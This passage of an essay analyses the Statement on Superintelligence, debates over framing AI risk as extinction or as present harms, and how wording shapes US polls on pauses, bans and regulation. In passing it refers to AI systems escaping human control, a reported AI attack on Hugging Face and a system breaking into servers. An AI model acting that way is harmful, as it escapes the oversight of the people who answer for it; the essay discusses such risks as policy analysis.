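The Statement on Superintelligence is meant to unite people around one demand while leaving them free to disagree about almost everything else. Its short introduction lists several reasons for concern, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction, and a signatory can care about any of them. The demand follows, along with its two conditions, which are agreement among scientists and support from the public.

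The introduction also says the organisers want to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. A senator who privately wants a ban may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone, and a long list of names shows her that others share her concern.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz places the new statement between the two public statements of 2023. It calls for more than the sentence on extinction did, but unlike the earlier letter, it doesn't call for an immediate pause. Mowshowitz had been glad that the pause letter existed. He now calls that a mistake, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. His view, as someone who signed the call for a prohibition,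 gives some support to the argument that an extreme demand can discredit milder ones.

The conditions let people sign for opposite reasons, and the comments in Hardin's press release show that they did. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "by far a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it immoral and completely unnecessary. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said readers could sign even if they thought never building superintelligence would be the greatest tragedy. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* explains why one couple signed after declining to back earlier appeals to "pause AI".

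The same conditions put other people off. One LessWrong commenter would happily have signed a text with only the scientific condition, but distrusted public opinion on critical decisions, citing Brexit. The policy writer Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried instead by "until proven safe", because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the condition was a compromise to please people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent, but agreed that most people would take the condition as a concession.

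Another complaint is that the compromise is an illusion. *Debating Superintelligence*, a DebateUS guide for student debaters, argues that nobody can cleanly meet either condition, so the prohibition is effectively permanent. The Statement does not specify who would measure the consensus or how much public support is enough. Mowshowitz himself doesn't think anyone can *prove* that a superintelligence is safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Signatories can leave the standard open, but legislators would have to choose one, and any choice would disappoint either Bengio or Fry.

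Tegmark wanted the new Statement to divide people as well as unite them. His *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* contrasts a camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely with one that doesn't want to race. Leaders of both camps had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction. He offered the new Statement to the chief executive of every American frontier AI company, and none signed.

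Some readers disliked being sorted into camps. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post complained that Tegmark didn't understand people who, like him, wanted to try for global coordination and invest in safety in case that failed, but didn't expect a responsible developer to stop alone. Another defended the division because the old alliance had grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence with people who don't. Tegmark also wrote that the racing camp tends to favour voluntary commitments over binding law. That description no longer fits Amodei, who proposed legislation in November 2026.

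### Is "superintelligence" too vague to ban?

A commenter who said he worked at OpenAI wrote that he didn't sign because people haven't agreed on how to define superintelligence or how to separate work on it from work on AI in general. He also expected a prohibition to push development into secrecy.

Tegmark replies that definitions come later. He argues that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that experts can write the law once the political will exists. This is a good defence of a petition, since vagueness is mainly a problem for policy, which needs definitions that courts can apply. But Ball also argued that any workable version of the Statement "would not feel nice to sign".

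The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues suggests that he was right about some versions. They replace the word "superintelligence" with limits on training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations):

- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, they need neither.

These limits are precise, but they go much further than the Statement's wording. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and nobody calls it superintelligent. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power. They would also restrict research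 on those algorithms. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argued that if superintelligence is years away, as the Statement's loudest critics believe, a reasonable version of the Statement's proposal would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. Supporters of either plan could say that it carries out the Statement.

Campaigners sometimes avoid the problem by including the danger in the definition. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Representative Greg Casar, in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". These definitions are also a form of framing, and they probably win more agreement than a neutral one would, because hardly anyone would defend uncontrollable AI. If a law used such a definition, a company that believed it could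 control its system would say that the ban didn't apply.

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

Ball's other objection was that a ban without global coordination would only delay superintelligence, while global coordination would require an organisation with frightening powers. This is an objection to a ban, not to asking whether superintelligence should be built. A person can think that nobody should build it and also that nobody can stop it. Asking her only how to build it safely would not make a ban easier to enforce. Doubts about enforcement might still affect polls, because some respondents will oppose a ban they would like but consider impossible.

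On the If Anyone Builds It book site, *Can a technology really be stopped?* cites precedents such as government controls on uranium enrichment and the licensing exam that every American state requires of hairdressers. Yudkowsky and Soares are not natural supporters of bans, since they think governments regulate most technologies too much. They say ordinary people could keep ChatGPT, though it would change less often. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the same site, replies that treaties against chemical and nuclear weapons did not lead to totalitarianism.

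Monitoring seems feasible for now. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* notes that satellites can see the data centres. It also warns that monitoring may remain feasible for only a few years, because algorithms are improving and hardware may shrink. The MIRI draft would require anyone who owns more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and need political will that does not exist.

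Yudkowsky and Soares expect fear to create the political will for a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that no government would race towards its own death once it understood the danger, and that signatories may have to use military force against one that didn't understand. They concede that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are far worse. Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI share human aims. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt even if the chance of extinction is only 10%. Governments could accept that argument with much less belief in the danger, but 10% is fairly close to the 5% risk that Yudkowsky and Soares think a reckless state might take, so a treaty based on it would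 depend much more on inspectors and threats.

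## The case for leading with present harms

Some advocates would start with people's current worries, such as a child's chatbot or their own job, and get to superintelligence later, if at all. The questions of how to build AI safely and whether to build it both concern systems more powerful than any that most people have used, and a parent worried about her son's chatbot may not care much about either.

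In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First predicts that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these symptoms and says the disease is billionaires who want to concentrate power and answer to nobody. John Sherman, the president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". A march directly against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew only somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

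Soares complains that advocates sound unconvincing when they talk about issues they consider secondary. This applies much more to Sherman than to McCoy, who thinks the everyday harms and the race to superintelligence have the same cause.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest research case for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies that reduce the risk, so their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about what to tell the public first.

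### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a poor topic to open with because people avoid thinking about their own death. They rely on terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and worldview. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the message.

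People also underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every four months, someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 and expects it to keep adding 1 each time will predict 10 after three years, but the true figure is 512. AI that helps build better AI might improve in this way, so a forecast of very rapid progress can sound absurd even to people who follow the argument.

The last barrier is a lack of personal reference. People remember information better and engage with it more when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people have encountered one only in films such as *The Terminator*.

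Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI. They infer it from research on other subjects, and their own examples fit personal reference much better than avoidance of thoughts about death. The clearest sign of public interest they found was a jump in Google searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose too, having stayed near zero through the pause letter, the 2023 extinction statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Interest rose even though Raine's story also reminds people of death, and Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by how easily parents can imagine losing a child.

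They make a similar argument about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with changing opinion. Nuclear war threatened everyone too, but millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If those memories explain the film's success, people will listen to a message about mass death as long as it resembles something they know.

Polling also gives reason to doubt that fear puts people off the subject. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, which was the most common reason. Their disagreement seems to come less from fear than from the issue's low salience, meaning that they consider it less important than other issues.

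### What people worried about in June 2025

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

Specific worries were more common, with 57% concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52% worried that their child would make friends with an AI and 69% that their child would have a romance with one. Women and poorer people were more worried than average. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. A Swedish follow-up, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), found that the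 public there was even gloomier and expected AI to worsen nearly every social problem on the list.

The same researchers report that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's own, say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The figures for jobs and relationships are about the same, so they don't show that people worry more about those than about loss of control. The case for starting with jobs or children therefore needs evidence that those worries would move people to act when worry about loss of control wouldn't.

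### The message test

The researchers looked for that evidence by testing which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

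Jobs came first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", and Transformer repeated this as a finding about what worries the public. But in the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

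This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{picks as strongest} - \text{picks as weakest}}{\text{number of times shown}}$$

If a jobs message appears 1,000 times, and people pick it as strongest 350 times and as weakest 150 times, it scores 0.20. An extinction message with those numbers reversed scores −0.20. People have to choose between messages, which helps when they would otherwise rate everything highly. But somebody who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages can make the same choices as somebody who would sign after none of them. The scores therefore rank the messages against each other but can't show how many people any of them would mobilise. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the low scores that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action".

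Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down its average. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as strongest about as often as weakest. One or two weak messages could have lowered the average for existential risk as well, though it would be surprising if they explained the whole gap.

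For anyone interested in a pause, the bigger problem is that the test doesn't specify what the petition is for. A respondent who chooses the jobs message might want retraining grants, a tax on automation or an end to frontier development. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for specific policies much more directly, using a seven-point scale to ask whether people supported government regulation that slows AI down, a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. A split-sample experiment could put these questions to people who had read either a jobs message or an extinction message.

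The message test could not make that comparison because every respondent saw a mixture of themes. It also did not compare the "how" question with the "whether" question. It varied the harm described, and an advocate can mention job losses when asking either question.

In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The three messages about children looked more dependable than those about jobs. They all did about equally well, and the researchers describe children's safety as a concern of both parties.

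The researchers had a stake in the answer, because Seismic had published its argument for everyday concerns before they ran the test. Their data also predate the incidents of summer 2026. If extinction messages do worse because nobody has seen AI escape human control, the attack on Hugging Face should have helped them, and Engagious did find its script more persuasive once the attack was added. Worry about jobs may also have grown since the test, so only a repeat would show whether the ranking of the messages has changed.

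### FrameWorks and the harm of bias

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends leading with a different present harm, bias against poor people and people of colour. The institute, a think tank that advises advocates on wording, wants them to explain that people choose the data behind AI and that the systems repeat society's prejudices. One of its examples is software that sends more police to neighbourhoods where police have already made many arrests.

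Unlike the message test, three survey experiments by FrameWorks Institute randomly assigned people to messages. They ran between July 2022 and March 2023, with 7,867 American adults in total. Some read a short message for at least 30 seconds, and a control group read nothing. People who read that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people scored 6.5% higher than the control group on understanding that biased generative AI causes harm. An echo message that left out power raised the score by only 1.75%.

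The researchers also asked about support for policies, including one very close to a conditional prohibition. It would halt the use and development of AI at existing companies until an independent assessor had examined its ethical impact and all concerns had been addressed. But the experimental results that FrameWorks Institute gives to support its advice are about beliefs, such as whether AI is unbiased or needs humans to function, and don't show whether any message increased support for the halt. In interviews, people who read about power or bias did suggest more regulation, along with better training for programmers and media literacy lessons, but there was no comparison group.

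Some of the recommended messages also made people less afraid of AI. In focus groups with 36 people in August 2023, examples of injustice moved the conversation from AI as an existential threat to preventing harm. Telling people that AI is not conscious seemed to reassure those who had thought it might take over. FrameWorks Institute considers this progress because people can then focus on what they can control, but someone who fears superintelligence would consider it a serious drawback. The reassurance also isn't a very good argument, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to break into a company's servers.

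So present harms, Sherman's side roads, don't always lead people towards the larger danger. The choice of harm also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues list bias among the topics that can seem abstract and remote, and their messages about inequality did poorly. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026) nonetheless turned the institute's findings into a toolkit for advocates. The survey experiments behind it were more than three years old by then, and the first began before ChatGPT was released.

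### From everyday worry to law

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about AI's effects on daily life will make AI more important to voters, who will then create "policy demand". Politicians would respond by passing laws that protect people from catastrophes as well as from the harms that first worried them. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

Nobody has shown that messages about jobs or children raise the salience of AI. The message test measured which messages people preferred, but didn't measure whether reading them made AI more important to anyone. The rise in searches after Raine's death is suggestive, but the researchers warn that searches are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation.

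Making a risk personal can draw attention away from policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which AI helped people imagine how cuts to science funding might affect their own lives. The stories made the consequences more concrete but sometimes left the political causes vague. In 13% of the responses that described how the exercise failed, people said it had focused on a personal predicament instead of on science funding. The workers who thought they should simply retrain had similarly focused on their own situation rather than on policy. FrameWorks Institute also found that people tended to blame AI's harms on individuals who misuse it, and so underestimated the need to regulate the industry.

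There is better evidence that people who worry about AI want it regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, found strong support for regulation, especially among people who saw AI as high risk. This correlation doesn't show that raising people's concern would change their views on policy. If support is already strong but AI ranks low among people's priorities, campaigners may gain more by making it a higher priority for those who already agree with them than by persuading others.

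The link between salience and policy has the most research behind it, but that research is about issues other than AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of civil rights, climate change and gun rights, and work suggesting that elites and institutions decide policy when the public isn't paying attention. Expressing concern may not be enough to influence policy. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concluded that policymakers "are not really listening".

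They offer an analogy for the last step, from narrow laws to protection against catastrophe. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were once separate issues but eventually became parts of one agenda called "the environment". They describe the analogy as a heuristic rather than a prediction, which is fair, since their evidence doesn't yet show any AI law following the same pattern.

### Laws that leave frontier development alone

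If a campaign about teenagers and chatbots led a legislature to set a minimum age for AI companions, a company could check its users' ages and still train a much more powerful model the same week. A fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI would not restrict training either. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. They also warn that the industry might dismiss the whole effort as a moral panic.

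Their answer is to use the same anger to demand broader rules: safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency with protection for whistleblowers. An agency that learned to test chatbots for conversations about suicide would have staff and legal powers that it could later use to test for hacking. This is plausible, but depends on how legislators write the law. If the law covers only products for children, the agency may never see a frontier model before release. All four measures also address how to build AI rather than whether to build it, so even if the campaign wins them all, anyone who wants a pause will still have to argue for one.

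Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, warned Transformer that a popular movement that tried to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. He added that the demands that rally a crowd, such as child safety laws and moratoriums on data centres, are not necessarily good policy. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever groups organise will shape the result. If people who worry about extinction stay out of politics, he said, the AI safety community's "concerns will be left out".

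Data centres are the hard case for Leicht's argument. Companies need them to train frontier models, so a national moratorium could slow frontier development even if the people who voted for it had never heard of superintelligence. But such a coalition could be easy to buy off. Neighbours who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills may well stop once the company offers to pay the bills.

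## What polls show when the question changes

Supporters of either framing can cite a favourable poll from September 2026. That month, American voters favoured a ban on superintelligence combined with a pause on advanced AI by 68% to 25%. American adults favoured a pause by only 48% to 31%, and very few wanted a complete stop. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within a month. The polls asked about different policies and offered different answers, and not all of them sampled the same population.

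### A pause, a slowdown or a stop

Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), respondents could say that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, or that it should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. More chose the pause (48%) than continued development (31%). According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 22% didn't know.

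Neither option was a slowdown, so respondents who wanted companies to keep improving AI, but more slowly, had to choose a pause, choose continuing, or say that they didn't know. CBS News and YouGov began a poll of 2,051 adults the day after Public First finished, and theirs did distinguish slowing down from stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it, and that very few want a complete stop.

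Both results can be right, because someone can support a pause, which ends, but oppose a complete stop, which may not. But some of the people who chose Politico's pause would presumably have chosen a slowdown if Public First had offered it. Nobody knows how many, because the two firms interviewed different people. An advocate who quotes only Politico's poll will probably overstate the demand for a halt. Quoting only the CBS poll may suggest that the public has rejected a pause, when it has rejected only a complete stop.

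Public First also attached a reason to each option, so its respondents were choosing between arguments as well as policies. The reason for a pause was that today's AI is "good enough". Someone who thinks today's AI is already dangerous might want a pause but reject that reason, as might someone who wants much better AI once researchers have made it safe. To choose the pause, either would have to accept that reason too. Blaze Media then described the other side as wanting development to continue "unabated", although a person can want both the benefits of advanced AI and strict rules for companies.

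### Two policies in one answer

The 68% comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced on 3 September. According to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Common Dreams reports that the firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the two measures together. Support came from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans.

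A voter who likes one half of the bill and dislikes the other has only one answer to give. Here is an invented group of 100 voters:

- 40 want both the ban and the pause.
- 20 want only the ban.
- 15 want only the pause.
- 25 want neither.

Suppose that, of 100 voters, 60 want a ban on superintelligence, 55 want a pause and 40 want both. A pollster who asks about both policies in one question will report 40% support if people say yes only when they want both, and 75% if they say yes when they want at least one. The reported figure can therefore be well below or well above the support for either policy, so it would be a mistake to quote the 68% as support for a ban.

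It is still 20 points higher than support for Politico's pause, and chance can't explain much of that gap. If both firms had drawn simple random samples, the gap's margin of error would be about 3 points either way.

Undecided respondents explain part of the gap in support between the Politico and Data for Progress polls. In Politico's poll, 22% didn't know, while at most 7% in Data for Progress's poll neither supported nor opposed the Sanders and Casar bill. Among people who took a side, 61% chose Politico's pause and 73% supported the bill, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

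Some of the undecided respondents probably don't vote. Blaze Media reports that 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters didn't know, so everyone else in the sample must have been considerably less sure for the total to reach 22%. Average support for a pause across the two groups of voters is about 51%. If people who voted in 2024 resemble the likely voters of 2026, the choice of sample accounts for roughly 3 of the 20 points.

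The rest could come from almost any other difference between the polls. Public First gave respondents a reason to continue, while Common Dreams' summary of the Data for Progress question mentions none. The bill's pause ends with something people can picture, a regulator with rules. Its ban applies to a product nobody uses yet, so voters may feel they have little to lose by supporting it.

### "Too fast": from 44% to 71%

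Several pollsters have asked a simpler question, whether AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought so in a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. The center interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow.

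Other pollsters got quite different answers to much the same question:

- In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the figure for February was 63%.
- The Economist and YouGov found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of 1,502 registered voters said so in September.
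- Digital Today mentions an earlier Politico survey that found only 44%, as well as polling by Semafor and Gallup that found 70%.

The highest and lowest of these figures are 27 points apart, although the questions were on the same subject. That is more than the 20-point gap between Politico's pause and the Sanders and Casar bill, so framing does not necessarily explain that gap. Two of the figures, 50% and 64%, differ by 14 points even though both are from September and the same country.

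The answers on offer may be part of the explanation. Pew let people say that they weren't sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost no one gave any other response. "Too fast" got nearly the same share in both polls, but "about right" got 19% in Pew's and 27% in AP-NORC's, and "too slow" got 2% and 8%. Unsure people seem mostly to say that the pace is fine when they have to choose, though the polls were seven months apart and opinion may also have changed. If so, leaving out "not sure" makes the public look more content with AI but no less worried.

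The same thing can happen with beliefs about extinction. Politico's poll produced the headline that about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A month later, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Most of the gap seems to come from including people who see a moderate risk. In Politico's poll, 17% said that destruction was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%, which is close to 33%.

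A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause, perhaps because they expect China to ignore it or don't trust the government to run it. So the 16-point gap between AP-NORC's 64% and Politico's 48% doesn't measure how many Americans want a slowdown without a pause.

### Nearly everybody wants regulation

Questions about guardrails get the largest majorities. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it was not. It used the same wording in April 2025, when 69% said so, which makes this one of the cleaner measures of change over time. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called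 it very urgent. Sanders has cited a poll in which 97% said AI safety regulation was necessary.

These figures are higher than those for a pause or a ban, but this doesn't prove that the "how" question persuades more people. They would be higher even if neither wording persuaded anybody, because most people who want to ban superintelligence will also tell Quinnipiac that the government isn't doing enough. The "how" figures therefore include them along with everybody who wants only safety tests.

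Quinnipiac's question also leaves open what "enough" would be. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when voters were asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, slightly more than chose state governments (26%) or Congress (24%). Only about one in ten wanted no regulation. Women and younger voters were more likely than average to want a careful approach to AI, and they were also the groups that leaned towards letting the industry monitor its own products. Support for regulating AI can therefore include support for industry self-regulation, which a campaigner probably wouldn't expect.

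People may also call regulation urgent without caring much about it. In the September poll that Gold reported, AI came last on a list of 13 issues. That poll and Fox News' May poll can both be accurate, because a voter asked about one problem at a time can call each one urgent, while a list prompts her to compare AI with other problems.

Some poll questions about developing AI carefully offer an unappealing alternative. The Axios Harris poll of May 2025 asked whether businesses should get AI right even if this meant slower progress, or advance rapidly despite errors. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% preferred to get it right and 23% chose rapid progress.

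The table compares these polls. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own, and the other questions are paraphrased. "Pace" means the pollster asked people to judge speed rather than a policy.

| Poll and date | Sample | Question and answers offered | Result | Asks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | US public | Should businesses get AI right, even if slowly, or advance rapidly despite errors? | 77% get it right, 23% advance rapidly | How | The Daily Beast |
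| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | National US poll | Should superintelligence wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | 64% say it should wait | Both | Hardin |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | How | Fox News |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? Or not sure? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure | Pace | Pew Research Center |
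| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | US adults | Is "the government doing enough" to regulate the use of AI? Yes or no | 13% yes, 74% no, 13% no answer | How | Quinnipiac University |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Americans | Is AI development moving too fast? | 71% too fast | Pace | Tech Newsday |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very | How | Balara |
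| Data for Progress, early September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose | Both | Common Dreams |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | Whether, for now | The Express Tribune, Blaze Media |
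| Alex Bores's new group, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Is AI moving too fast? | Half say too fast | Pace | Gold |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? Answers included slowing down and stopping completely | More for slowing than stopping, very few for a complete stop | Whether, and how fast | CBS News |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right | Pace | Labow, Los Angeles Times |
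| Bryson Gillette, end of September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Support or oppose companies building superintelligence? | 58% oppose | Whether | Mousicos |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Americans | Support or oppose new data centres in the US? | About two-thirds oppose | Neither | The Pulse of NH |

Opposition to new data centres is more common than support for Politico's pause, but local costs may explain much of it. The ABC poll found even more opposition to data centres in people's own communities, so the two-thirds figure is weak evidence that people want AI itself to slow down.

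### What superintelligence means, and until when

A pollster who asks about superintelligence has to explain it, since few people have a settled idea of what it is. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, told voters it meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Strategy and persuasion are reasonable examples, but they are also the abilities an AI would need to outwit people. If the firm had mentioned medicine and engineering instead, fewer people might have objected. In the same survey, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

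The firm's question also specified that *companies* would build superintelligence, so the 58% may include people who would trust a public laboratory, or an international project like CERN, to build it.

In the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement on Superintelligence, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, Hardin reports. Including this condition in the question should, in principle, raise support, because permanent opponents and people who only want proof first can both agree to it. The press release doesn't give separate figures for the two groups, so a legislator can't learn from it how many would still object if scientists did agree and construction began. The reported condition is also weaker than the Statement's, which requires public support as well.

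This 64% is six points higher than Bryson Gillette's 58%, but the polls were almost a year apart and defined superintelligence differently, and only one of them mentioned companies. Comparing them therefore can't isolate the effect of the condition, which might be 15 points or zero.

Hardin also reports that 73% of respondents to the institute's poll supported robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. If the institute asked all respondents these questions, at least 37% must have backed both regulation and the conditional prohibition, because 73% and 64% add up to 137%. The overlap could be as high as 64%. Many people apparently see no conflict between "how" and "whether", though advocates argue over which to lead with.

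Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that number by subtracting the 5% who support the status quo from 100%, which counts everyone who wants regulation or had no opinion as an opponent of the race. By the same method, a critic could say that 36% of Americans don't agree that superintelligence should wait for the scientists.

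### China

President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and opponents of a pause often make the same argument. If this worry is strong enough, polls that don't mention China will overstate support for restrictions.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters could choose a careful approach to AI, to manage the risks to the United States, or rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach, even though the alternative came with a patriotic argument. But the careful option included no warning that America would fall behind, or even that development would be slower, so voters could choose it and assume that America would win anyway. The headline changed "careful" to "go slow". Voters who wanted rapid development for the sake of new medicines had to endorse a race with China to choose it.

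Public First asked explicitly about the tradeoff between AI safety and keeping up with other countries. Digi24, a Romanian news site, reports on the full Politico survey, which covered the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept falling behind other countries on AI for the sake of safety. Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Canadians may mind falling behind less because their country has less of a lead to lose.

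In the same survey, support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, a difference of only six points across six countries with different politics, AI industries and laws. In the United States alone, support varied by 20 points across polls that differed in policy, wording and pollster. This suggests that the question affects support more than the country does. Digi24 reported that a majority of adults in these countries wanted a pause, but that is true of Britain at most.

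AP-NORC instead asked people to rate several goals for government policy, including competing with China. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. This suggests that China is not most people's first concern, but people could rate both goals highly without having to choose between them. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, did address that choice. She rejected the idea that Americans have to do something merely because China is doing it.

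Only a split-sample experiment could show how much a mention of China reduces support for a pause. Comparing the Fox News and Politico polls cannot show this, because "careful development" and "a pause" are different policies.

### Sponsors, samples and the news

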